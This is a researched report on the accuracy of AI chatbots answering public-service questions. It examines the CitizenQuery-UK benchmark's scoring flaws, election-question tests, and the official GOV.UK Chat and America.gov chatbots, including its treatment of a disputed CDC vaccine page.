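The instructions to Qwen also made the test easier than real life, because they limited its questions to definite information, with no "may", "might", "possibly" or "could". Official pages often use such words when the answer depends on the reader's circumstances, which was the case for about a quarter of the answerable questions in Sun and colleagues' set.

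Majithia and colleagues marked each answer against the expected answer, not the whole page, because a page may contain one rule for people under 18 and another for people who aren't British citizens. A model checking against the whole page would have to work out which rules applied to the person asking. That is a sensible reason, but Qwen had to work out the same thing when it wrote the expected answer, and if it dropped a condition, the marking wouldn't show the omission.

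### How the score works

A small classifier first removed the answers in which a model had abstained. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, split each remaining answer into atomic claims, as it had already split the expected answers into facts. It then judged whether the expected answer supported each claim. The score combines two fractions, where K is the number of facts in the expected answer:

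Precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the model's answer

Recall = supported claims ÷ K, with a maximum of 1

Score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when a model adds claims that the expected answer doesn't support. Recall rises with each supported claim until there are K of them. The score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays closer to the lower number. Suppose the expected answer has five facts and a model makes ten claims, five of them supported. Precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so the score is 0.67, while an ordinary average would be 0.75.

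The formula comes from SAFE, an earlier method that checks claims by searching the web. Majithia and colleagues did not search the web because a search can return false or outdated pages, and they consider GOV.UK the only authoritative source on these questions.

### What the eleven models scored

The table gives the results when the models received no sample answers to imitate. "Surplus claims" is the average number of claims in a model's answer beyond the number of facts in the expected answer.

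| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Abstained | Surplus claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.183 | 0.38% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.217 | 0.16% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.233 | 0.71% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.245 | 0.00% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.226 | 0.80% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.329 | 0.20% | 14.2 |
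| ChatGPT o3 | 0.810 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.20% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.797 | 0.933 | 0.309 | 0.22% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.787 | 0.938 | 0.319 | 0.60% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.320 | 0.40% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 0.269 | 1.37% | 5.7 |

Every model's median is above its mean, because most answers scored well and a minority scored very badly. ChatGPT 5.2's figures are roughly what you'd get if 15% of its answers scored 0 and the rest scored 0.96. Someone who asks a single question can't tell whether the answer is one of the bad ones.

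A low score doesn't always mean the answer is false. If the expected answer explains how to apply online and the model correctly explains how to apply by post, few of its claims will match.

With only 500 questions, the mean for each ChatGPT model could easily be off by 0.03 in either direction, so the small differences between ChatGPT 5.2 and either Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3 don't show which model is better.

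The models abstained so rarely that classifier errors may account for most of the recorded abstentions. The classifier wrongly flagged about 0.67% of ordinary answers as abstentions, and only Kimi K2's rate is clearly higher. The Open Data Institute complains that AI is "not brave enough" to admit ignorance, and argues that no advice is better than bad advice. This criticism is reasonable for models working from memory, which can't detect whether a payment rate has changed since their training. However, the classifier counted answers with disclaimers as ordinary answers, so the models may have told people to check with an official source more often than these rates indicate.

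### Guardian's Allowance and the Sure Start grant

The Open Data Institute also published a few of the wrong answers. One was about a payment for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. According to GOV.UK's *Guardian's Allowance*, the payment is worth £22.95 a week (nearly £1,200 a year), tax-free and on top of Child Benefit.

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, told a carer that she was eligible only if she was the guardian of a child who had died. The model seems to have mixed up who had died, an error strange enough that many readers would notice it.

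The same answer also included the much more plausible error that the carer couldn't get the allowance if she received other benefits for the child. In fact, she has to qualify for Child Benefit to get it, so a carer who already received Child Benefit could rule herself out and never apply. Many benefits do exclude people who receive another one, so she'd have little reason to suspect a mistake.

In another case, Qwen3 32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, which it isn't. The test's published instructions supply the asker's region with her question, so the model probably had her location and still applied a rule from another part of the UK. She might spend time applying for a grant she can't get instead of looking for help she can.

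The scoring formula gives such an error no extra weight. Suppose Qwen3 had made ten claims about the grant and only the one about Scotland was wrong. The precision would be 0.9. If the expected answer had nine facts or fewer, the recall would be 1 and the score 0.95, better than Qwen3's typical answer, even though the other nine claims would be useless to a woman in Scotland.

Qwen3 also told a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines which return it must file and when. A human adviser would probably have asked first. A model can't earn credit on the benchmark for asking, because each model gets one reply and a clarifying question contains no claims to mark as supported.

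The institute chose these examples for publication, so they show how answers go wrong but not how often. Two of the three models involved are also small ones that few members of the public use as chatbots.

### Full marks without the exception

The recall part of the formula has a more basic flaw, because it counts the model's supported claims, not the expected facts that the answer includes. Suppose the expected answer about Guardian's Allowance contains these five facts:

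- It is for someone bringing up a child whose parents have died.
- It pays £22.95 a week.
- It comes on top of Child Benefit.
- It is tax-free.
- A carer may still be eligible if one parent is alive.

A model's answer then contains five claims: the allowance is for people raising a child whose parents have died, it pays £22.95 a week, it is an addition to Child Benefit, it doesn't replace Child Benefit, and it is tax-free. The expected answer supports all five, so precision and recall are both 5 ÷ 5, and the score is 1.0.

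The model's answer includes the Child Benefit rule twice but leaves out the exception. A grandmother raising her late daughter's son may well qualify if she has tried and failed to find the boy's father, but after reading this answer she'd probably conclude that she doesn't.

To measure coverage properly, the judge would have to check whether each expected fact appears in the model's answer. In this example it would find four of the five, so coverage would be 0.8 and the combined score 0.89, which would at least reflect the missing fact.

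Majithia and colleagues chose the formula partly to stop a model from inflating its score by repeating one correct fact, but it doesn't prevent that either. A model that made the same supported claim five times would also score 1.0 here. Such repetition is plausible, since the researchers describe Claude's longest answers as containing tables and repeated or loosely related information.

The formula can also penalise a model for giving a more complete answer than the expected one. If Qwen left the exception out of the expected answer, including it would count as making an unsupported claim. A model that included the exception and got the other four facts right would have a precision of 0.8 and a score of 0.89, while a model that gave only those four facts would score 1.0.

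### The answer key and the judge

Majithia and colleagues treat each expected answer as a perfect representation of the facts on the page, but one of their published examples casts doubt on this. A girl under 18 asks how to get financial help to pay an employee's tax refund. The expected answer says the refund usually takes up to three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" if she provides her bank details. Ten days is less than three weeks, so the "but" makes no sense, and the model that wrote the answer probably garbled a sentence about faster payment. A tested model that explained the timing correctly could lose marks.

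Three people reviewed the same sample of 100 pairs twice, and the team used their comments to improve the instructions. The paper doesn't report how many expected answers the reviewers found to be wrong. Expected answers also go out of date as GOV.UK changes. A model that gives a new payment rate will lose marks if the expected answer still has the old one, so the team plans regular updates.

The judge also seems to have been lenient. On average, Claude's answers made 16.6 more claims than the expected answers had facts. Suppose an expected answer has 10 facts and Claude makes 27 claims. Even with a recall of 1, Claude would need a precision of about 0.86 to reach its median score of 0.923, so the judge would have to find support for 23 claims in a text containing 10 facts. If each fact could support only one claim, the score would be 0.54.

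Repetition probably explains little of this gap, since the researchers checked the lists of claims and found that even long ones rarely contained overlapping items. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, probably accepted many claims that weren't in the expected answer, perhaps because they were plausible or because it had learned them elsewhere. The researchers report only minor differences between the judge and humans in a sample of 100 outputs from various stages, but they give no agreement rate for this step.

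Llama 3.1 8B judged the answers and was also one of the 11 models tested, so it marked its own work. It scored higher than ChatGPT 5.2. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured itself, but note that researchers disagree about whether models do this. The Open Data Institute takes the results as evidence that small models often do about as well as large ones and may suit the public sector better because they cost less. The comparison is weak support for choosing a small model, because the judge was itself a small model. The advice to avoid long contracts with one supplier is reasonable in any case.

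None of the models could search the web. Many people use chatbots that can, and Liu and colleagues found that search raised scores on public-sector questions by an average of 10 percentage points. The results are also weak evidence about a system like the UK government's chatbot, which draws only on guidance published on GOV.UK, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

The February results still seem to be the latest, and no results have appeared for models released later in 2026. *OpenGovCorpus*, which Majithia, Shinde and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop, describes an earlier version of the benchmark with about 7,500 pairs.

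### Whether brevity made the models less accurate

The experiment doesn't establish the Open Data Institute's claim that models became less accurate when researchers forced them to be more concise. If true, this would be a problem for anyone designing a public service, because people generally want short answers.

The researchers ran the test again after showing the models three sample questions with answers, a method called few-shot prompting. The questions covered council tax arrears, Tax-Free Childcare and learning to drive. The sample answers were a little over 100 words each, longer than most of the expected answers. The accompanying instructions asked for a "concise, factual response", but the paper describes the prompt without examples only as "basic", so the effect of asking for brevity can't be separated from the effect of showing examples.

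Five of the 11 models became more talkative after seeing the examples.

| Model | Change in claims per answer | Change in mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.4 | −0.045 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | −1.7 | +0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.5 | −0.043 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.0 | −0.006 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.8 | −0.010 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.6 | −0.012 |
| ChatGPT 4o | +0.1 | +0.010 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | +0.2 | +0.013 |
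| Qwen3 32B | +0.7 | +0.031 |
| ChatGPT o3 | +1.1 | −0.030 |
| Kimi K2 | +1.9 | +0.054 |

Mean scores fell for six models and rose for five, and the average change across all 11 was a drop of only 0.003. According to the paper's text, the model that wrote more and scored lower was ChatGPT 5.2, but the paper's tables show that it was o3. The changes for the ChatGPT models are all small enough that they could be due to chance.

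Still, among the seven models that answered the full 7,355 questions, all five that wrote less scored lower, and both that wrote more scored higher. The formula itself could produce this pattern. Recall depends on how many supported claims a model makes, so a short answer has fewer chances to reach K and may score lower even when everything in it is true. If the judge is lenient, additional claims lower precision only slightly.

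The institute instead suggests that when models condense their answers, they don't prioritise GOV.UK over other sources. But the models had no sources to consult, and a claim counted as "unsupported" if it was missing from the expected answer, even if it appeared on GOV.UK. In its summary of the research, the institute says more cautiously that AI "sometimes" gets more things wrong when it has to say less.

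A fair test would give a model the same questions and instructions with different word limits, then check which facts and exceptions the answers kept. A short answer has to leave something out, and omitting an exception that applies to the reader matters more than omitting background.

### Voting questions before the US midterms

A more recent test checked whether the AI products people use give correct answers. Before the US elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had the company Dewey Digital put common voter questions to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The questions were copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October the company had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

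Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. The second figure, which has no equivalent in CitizenQuery-UK, is more useful because it separates harmless errors from those that could keep someone from voting.

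Error rates varied so widely by product that an average across AI chatbots is a poor guide to the one a voter is using. On voting questions, about one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Across all subjects, including candidates and their policies, Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors.

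According to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, OpenAI announced before the vote that ChatGPT would use current information from the organisation Democracy Works on registration, deadlines and polling places, starting in the autumn. That may have contributed to ChatGPT's lower error rate, but the published results don't include a comparison from before the change. Either way, supplying current data is a more promising remedy for outdated deadlines than a warning that AI can make mistakes.

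Other tests reported higher rates, partly because they counted different things. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers to general English-language questions about US voting were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. An incomplete answer could be one that drops a qualification, such as giving a registration deadline without saying that it applies only to people registering by post. Anchor Change also mentions a test by the British think tank Demos, which found misinformation in answers to 34% of its questions about the 2026 Scottish election.

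A wrong answer does less harm if it sends the voter to a page where she can check it. The States United Democracy Center, a US nonprofit, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI and found that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. In the sample that Gardner describes, local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of all citations and national outlets supplied 10.8%. A local paper may report a deadline correctly but not update the article when the state changes the date.

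Unlike the models in CitizenQuery-UK, these products often failed to answer. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of the replies to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal is safer than a wrong deadline if the voter knows where else to look. Spanish speakers also had less help finding other sources, because only 15% of the official pages cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish.

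## GOV.UK Chat, a government chatbot limited to official pages

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, launched GOV.UK Chat in the government's mobile app on 14 May 2026. The chatbot has access only to GOV.UK, so it can't cite a local newspaper for a deadline that an official page also gives, as the AI products in the election test could. GDS rates 90% of the chatbot's answers as accurate. Tax specialists who tried it soon found answers that were wrong or that understated a condition, so limiting the chatbot to official pages hasn't stopped it from misrepresenting them.

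App users had been able to use GOV.UK Chat since 26 March, though the Government Digital Service (GDS) did not publicise it. By the launch, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The possible audience is much larger, since the app has 563,000 registered users, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

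### From the question to a checked answer

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), GDS's parent department, published the official design record, *GOV.UK Chat*, in October 2025 for a pilot of the app version. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. GDS filters out those likely to contain personal data and others unsuitable for a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000 (80,000 according to the launch publicity). Software splits these into roughly 700,000 passages, about seven per page. Whenever a department publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the chatbot's index, which should largely avoid the delays that affect Google's index.

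GOV.UK Chat rejects any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the American company Anthropic, then classifies the question, and the software retrieves the passages closest to it in meaning. Claude writes an answer from those passages and lists the pages it used. Claude is instructed to ignore what it learned in training, but the instruction can't guarantee that it will. A model then checks the answer for advice, tone and quality, and the user sees the answer only if it passes.

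The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a partial remedy for the problem of cutting up pages. The software splits each page at its headings and gives Claude each retrieved passage with a description of the page and the headings above the passage. Claude can then match a list of exceptions to the rule they belong to, but only if the search retrieves that list.

According to the Government Digital Service's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*, the chatbot cannot access separate government websites such as that of the Office for National Statistics, other departments' online services, or anything a person has entered when applying for a passport or benefit. It also doesn't use the detailed manuals of HMRC, the UK tax authority, so the accountants' institute ICAEW warns in *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) that the chatbot may not suit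 more complex tax questions.

### When it asks, declines or warns

The kind of response Claude gives depends on what the user appears to want. It returns greetings, and it answers requests for advice by explaining that the chatbot doesn't give any. If GOV.UK covers only part of a question, it gives a partial answer and points the user to the nearest guidance. GDS considers a partial answer, or none, better than a misleading one.

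In the first of its two large pilots, GDS noticed that some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question. It then made the chatbot ask clarifying questions when requests were ambiguous, as *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* explains.

*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes three introductory screens for new users. The first explains the chatbot's purpose, the second warns that AI can make mistakes and encourages people to check the sources, and the third explains how GDS uses their conversations. Every answer comes with links. The official guidance page, *About GOV.UK Chat*, also warns that AI tools can "hallucinate", or confidently provide false information.

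The government was less cautious in its press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), where it promised "clear, reliable answers instantly". Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds in testing, which is quick enough, but "reliable" is hard to reconcile with an on-screen instruction to check them.

### Trials since 2023

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first version of GOV.UK Chat in 2023 with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. After internal tests and a trial with a dozen people, GDS invited 1,000 users to try the chatbot. GDS reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that answers did not reach the accuracy a site like GOV.UK needs. Experts found a few hallucinations, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some pages were too long for the system to process, so questions about them could go unanswered.

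Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. This is awkward for an official chatbot, since the name is one of the main reasons to use it.

For the first large pilot, GDS moved the chatbot to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and linked to it from 30 business pages, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. By the second large pilot, which ran in the app in October 2025, GDS had switched to Claude.

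| Stage | Model | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, reported January 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 1,000 invited | not published |
| Website pilot, from late 2024 | GPT-4o | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| App pilot, October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 641 | 2,670 |
| App, 26 March to 14 May 2026 | Claude | over 7,800 | over 15,000 |

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy score rose from 76% in GDS's earliest benchmark to 90% in its latest. The models, the design and probably the test questions changed between the two, so it is unclear which change caused the rise.

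In the first experiment, in 2023, nearly 70% of 157 survey respondents found GOV.UK Chat's responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the later app pilot, the figures were 73% and 64%. Those percentages seem to come from only 45 survey responses, so they would be 33 and 29 people, too few for small differences to be meaningful. But people evidently liked the 2023 version about as much as the later one, even though GDS's experts had judged its accuracy too low, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot's answers are right.

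### What the 90% measures

Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and they count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS says that failed answers often address only part of a question. This test is stricter than the one Xu and colleagues applied to Google's AI Overviews, because an incomplete answer can fail it. GDS's design record lists factual precision and factual recall among its measures, so the team does try to detect missing facts. But it has published only the overall score, so outsiders can't tell how many failures were incomplete and how many were false.

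GDS also reports that the chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions, meaning those that government guidance covers. It doesn't say whether the 90% accuracy figure applies to all in-scope questions or only to those that got an answer. It seems to be the second, because GDS describes assessors rating "an answer" and because at most 88% of in-scope questions can get an accurate answer if only 88% get one at all. The 90% can be a share of all in-scope questions only if GDS counts some refusals as accurate or measured the two rates on different sets of questions.

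On the likelier reading:

Share of in-scope questions with an accurate answer = 0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79

Out of 100 questions the chatbot ought to be able to answer, it would answer about 79 accurately, give answers that are not fully accurate to 9, and leave 12 unanswered. The unanswered questions are the lesser problem, because the people who asked them know they still have to look elsewhere.

GDS says performance after the soft launch matched the pilot, but it has not published new figures. If so, and if all 15,000 questions were in scope, people received roughly 1,300 answers that fell short of the standard in those seven weeks. Many of these were probably incomplete rather than false.

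### A heating payment and a house for a sister

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested the chatbot in May 2026 with a range of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the exchanges in detail.

A pensioner with a pension of £33,000 asked whether the government would want back the winter fuel payment, which helps with heating bills. The chatbot's answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." Pensioners have to repay the money if their total taxable income is over £35,000, so the answer was right if the pensioner had no other income. If the pensioner also earned £3,000 from a part-time job, the total would be £36,000 and the answer would be wrong.

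The chatbot then suggested checking whether income was over the threshold, and it linked to the right guidance. The answer therefore includes the qualification, but only after a flat "no", and LITRG worries that people will stop reading there. An opening such as "Not if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less" would have been true for everyone and barely longer.

The chatbot could have asked about other income, but GDS designed its clarifying questions for ambiguous requests, and this request was clear but left out a fact. Claude would need to have read the rule to know that the fact mattered, and it seems to decide how to respond before the system retrieves any guidance. If so, the chatbot will tend not to ask when a condition depends on something the user didn't think to mention.

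The chatbot's second answer was worse. LITRG asked whether someone who gave a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax, which people pay on the increase in value of things they sell or give away. The chatbot said no tax would be due, but the tax authority generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. If a woman buys a flat for £150,000 to rent out and gives it to her sister when it is worth £250,000, she has made a gain of £100,000 for tax purposes, even though she received no money for it. Whether she owes tax depends on other facts, but someone who trusted the chatbot wouldn't know to check.

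This answer was wrong. LITRG doesn't say what caused the error. Claude may have applied the separate rule for married couples, who generally don't pay the tax when they give things to each other. The missing HMRC manuals are a less convincing explanation, since the market value rule is basic.

LITRG also got a good answer when it asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to complete a tax return. The chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income, warned that other circumstances might still require a return, and explained how else the tax office collects the tax. The question is much like the one about the heating payment, since both give a single figure and involve a threshold that isn't the only condition, so the chatbot can evidently handle such questions well but doesn't always do so.

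### The childcare answer

The best-known criticism concerns tax-free childcare, a government contribution to working parents' childcare costs. The Times published it around the time of the launch, reporting the concerns of Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer. Horton's *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) mentions the newspaper's childcare example and another about capital gains tax. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* describes the exchange more fully.

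GOV.UK Chat was asked how a £1,000 increase in income would affect the eligibility of a parent with an income of £99,000. It reportedly replied that the parent would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level.

A parent loses tax-free childcare if their "adjusted net income" goes over £100,000, a limit the parent in the question had just reached. AJ Bell's *How high earning parents could miss out on £20,000 of child support* explains that this includes income from savings, investments and property as well as earnings, and that tax-free childcare is worth up to £2,000 per child. A parent who earned exactly £100,000 and had no other income would still qualify, but £50 of taxable savings interest would put them over the limit.

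The department told National Technology News that it disputed Neidle's description of the answers as misleading and that the chatbot had responded appropriately (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). The department has a point, because the chatbot's conclusion may well have been right for the figures in the question. But one of GDS's own six criteria for a good answer is that it includes all necessary details, and someone who asks about a pay rise to £100,000 needs to know that the limit is £100,000.

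Which?, the British consumer organisation, made a similar but weaker complaint. It asked whether a person starts paying income tax at £12,570 a year, and the chatbot correctly said no. Which? thought this answer might mislead because tax begins on the next penny. But someone who earns £1 over the tax-free allowance owes about 20p, while a parent who goes £1 over the childcare limit can lose £2,000 per child.

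### Refusals and a landlord's expenses

A Which? reporter also ran into the chatbot's checks when asking how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. At first the chatbot replied that it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer. On the third attempt, a message appeared saying that the response didn't meet the content guidelines because it might be unclear, misleading or professional advice. Apparently Claude had written an answer and the final check had blocked it. Rewording the question didn't help.

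The checks therefore stopped an answer that looked like advice, but they had let through the false statement about the gift of a house. A model that checks for advice or an unsuitable tone is unlikely to flag a plain statement of a rule, even if it is wrong. To catch the error, the model would have to compare the answer with the guidance and identify what the answer left out.

In response to a question about tax on rental income, the chatbot correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free and gave the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It left out that a landlord must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting actual expenses. A landlord with £8,000 in rent and £3,000 in repair bills might therefore deduct both and declare a profit of £4,000 instead of £5,000. The chatbot also left out that landlords can't simply deduct mortgage interest as an expense.

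Which? also criticised the answer for not mentioning Making Tax Digital, new reporting rules for landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. That seems harsh, because the chatbot gave a detailed answer when Which? asked about those rules directly, and a short answer can't include every related rule. The choice between the allowance and expenses is different because it affects the sum the landlord is trying to work out.

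### How far the tests contradict GDS

LITRG thought its results pointed to accuracy below 90% on tax, but it acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than GDS's and covered only tax. Neither it nor Which? published a count of right and wrong answers. Finding a few bad answers doesn't contradict GDS's figure. If each answer has a 90% chance of being accurate, the chance that ten answers are all accurate is:

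0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A tester who asked ten questions, or a family that used the chatbot ten times in a year, would therefore have about a two in three chance of getting at least one faulty answer. The critics' examples show what a failure looks like but are less useful for estimating how often failures occur.

The 90% accuracy figure is an average across all topics, so it doesn't show whether answers are less accurate on tax, one of the topics people ask about most, than on driving licences. It also doesn't distinguish a missing detail that nobody needed from one that costs a parent £2,000. GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot, which should be enough for at least a rough breakdown by topic.

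The 90% figure also comes from the government itself. In March 2026 the minister Baroness Lloyd told Parliament that the government had assessed the chatbot through user testing and "independent evaluation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in GDS's account, the people who judged accuracy worked for GDS and other departments. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested the chatbot's safety rather than its accuracy, by trying to make it misbehave. The chatbot did well in that test, and GDS reports that all 508 attempts to trick it during the pilots failed.

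The government justifies the chatbot partly by saying that it saves time. Users said it did, and a few said it had spared them a phone call. Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and the government cites research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. According to DSIT's design record, people found answers faster and more easily with the chatbot than by browsing GOV.UK alone, but about as well as with the site's ordinary search. For someone who would otherwise have used the search box, the benefit is probably convenience rather than speed. Unlike search, the chatbot can combine several pages, but the reader then no longer sees each rule in its original place.

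GDS also claims that the chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used AI assistants, but GDS doesn't name them or give their scores. The claim is plausible, because Liu and colleagues found that models mostly failed on such questions when they didn't have the right page. The Open Data Institute's CitizenQuery test can't confirm or refute it, because the models it tested answered from memory.

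Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context", but GDS's published findings include no test against human advisers. Public Sector Network points out that an adviser can ask for more information, look up a person's circumstances or pass the case to a specialist, so comparing single answers leaves out much of what the adviser does.

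The links are an advantage over a chatbot that cites a forum or a law firm, because they at least lead to the right source. They also shift responsibility to the user. Which? explains that HMRC may have to stand by its own wrong advice if a taxpayer reasonably relied on it, but that a chatbot user is unlikely to win with this argument because the chatbot repeatedly reminds users to check the guidance. A woman who gave away a flat because of its answer would still owe the tax, and possibly a penalty.

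### Changes since the launch

In the autumn of 2026, the chatbot was still available only in the app, and *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), still called it experimental. GDS had announced in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) that it planned to extend the chatbot to the whole website. In March 2026, it expected to start testing how to do this later that year.

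In August GDS said its next priority was helping people ask their first question, especially those with little experience of AI. Users had told it that the chatbot seemed more capable than they expected from a government, and GDS said it didn't want the design to overstate what the tool could do. It is also working on a way to hand users over to a department's staff. That would probably help the pensioner with the part-time job more than another warning would, provided the chatbot could detect when to hand a question over.

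The 90% accuracy figure from March still seems to be the latest. DSIT hasn't updated its design record since the pilot, so it isn't clear whether the chatbot still uses Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from May 2025. GDS built the system so that it could switch to newer models.

GDS won't write fixes for individual questions because it wants every improvement to work across all of GOV.UK. This avoids the weakness of Google's search-by-search removals after the liver test story, but a known bad answer can stay wrong until a general improvement happens to correct it. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) described LITRG's questions again in July but reported the answers from May. There seems to be no published test of whether the chatbot now answers them correctly.

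## America.gov and the problem of a disputed official source

The US government launched a chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026, four and a half months after GOV.UK Chat. Like the British chatbot, it is supposed to answer only from official sources, which works well when those sources are right. But the main medical bodies in the United States think the government's health pages are wrong about vaccines, so an answer can match its source and still mislead a parent.

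### What the chatbot can do

Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that America.gov draws on about 29,000 government websites. The White House's National Design Studio built the site. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other federal agencies, runs it. The site uses two AI models: Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from one of Elon Musk's companies. A user types a question and gets a plain-language answer with links to official pages.

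At the launch of America.gov, President Trump complained of "tens of thousands of terrible government websites" and more than 10,000 forms, and said people would use the new site instead (Legum, 2026, *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*). But the site can't yet process applications, so anyone who wants a passport or Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people, still has to apply elsewhere. According to the site, it will handle applications, enrolment and tracking in 2027.

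Robles (2026) reports in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* that Trump also signed an executive order requiring agencies to connect many of their services to the site. Stan adds that the order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year but exempts tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. The White House budget office has 90 days, until 28 December, to tell agencies how to connect. In *America.gov wants AI to deal with government bureaucracy for you*, a TechRadar reporter found the site useful but was nervous about where it was heading. The worry is reasonable, because a wrong answer will do more harm once people can act on it in the same window.

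New York City had already tried an official chatbot for business owners, MyCity, which it launched in October 2023 using Microsoft's AI technology. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, employers that they could take a share of workers' tips, and shops that they could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. The mayor, Eric Adams, admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down to save money.

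MyCity's errors were easy to identify because the law was clear and anyone could compare the answers with it. Answers about vaccines are harder to judge when the government and the medical profession disagree.

### A doctor's 37 questions

Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist and CBS News's medical correspondent, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 health questions as soon as it launched, covering autism, vaccines and other subjects. It got some right and some wrong. CBS published the results on 30 September in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*.

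On launch day the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". America.gov promises "simple answers only from official government sources", and Gounder points out that its health answers cite agencies Kennedy runs, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency. A patient who uses America.gov to check her doctor's advice on vaccines may therefore get the position of Kennedy's department.

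Thirty-seven questions are too few for a precise error rate. Even if they were a random sample and the chatbot got half of them right, its true success rate could be from about 34% to 66%. Questions about autism and vaccines aren't a random sample, because they are about the subjects on which an official source is most likely to be in dispute. They are useful for finding faults but a poor guide to how the chatbot handles other subjects, such as passport renewals.

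Each answer also needs separate marks for faithfulness and truth, because it could agree with the CDC's page and contradict the medical evidence.

### What the CDC changed

For years the CDC told parents on a web page that vaccines do not cause autism. It changed the page in November 2025, and Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025), a fiercely critical article on a technology blog, reported the change on the 21st. In the new text, quoted in Pezzulo's *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety* (2026), the CDC says the statement that vaccines do not cause autism is "not an evidence-based claim" because "studies have not ...". It also says health authorities have ignored a possible link. Kennedy told the New York Times that he had ordered the change himself.

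At first the CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and explained in a footnote that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. A model that took its answer from the heading would have given the opposite message from one that used the text below, even if both linked to the same page.

Medical bodies rejected the new wording. The American Academy of Pediatrics responded that more than 40 good studies of over 5.6 million people had found no link between vaccines and autism. A World Health Organization committee reaffirmed in December 2025 that vaccines do not cause autism. The consumer group CSPI took the same position in *Vaccines don’t cause autism. Here’s how we know* (2026).

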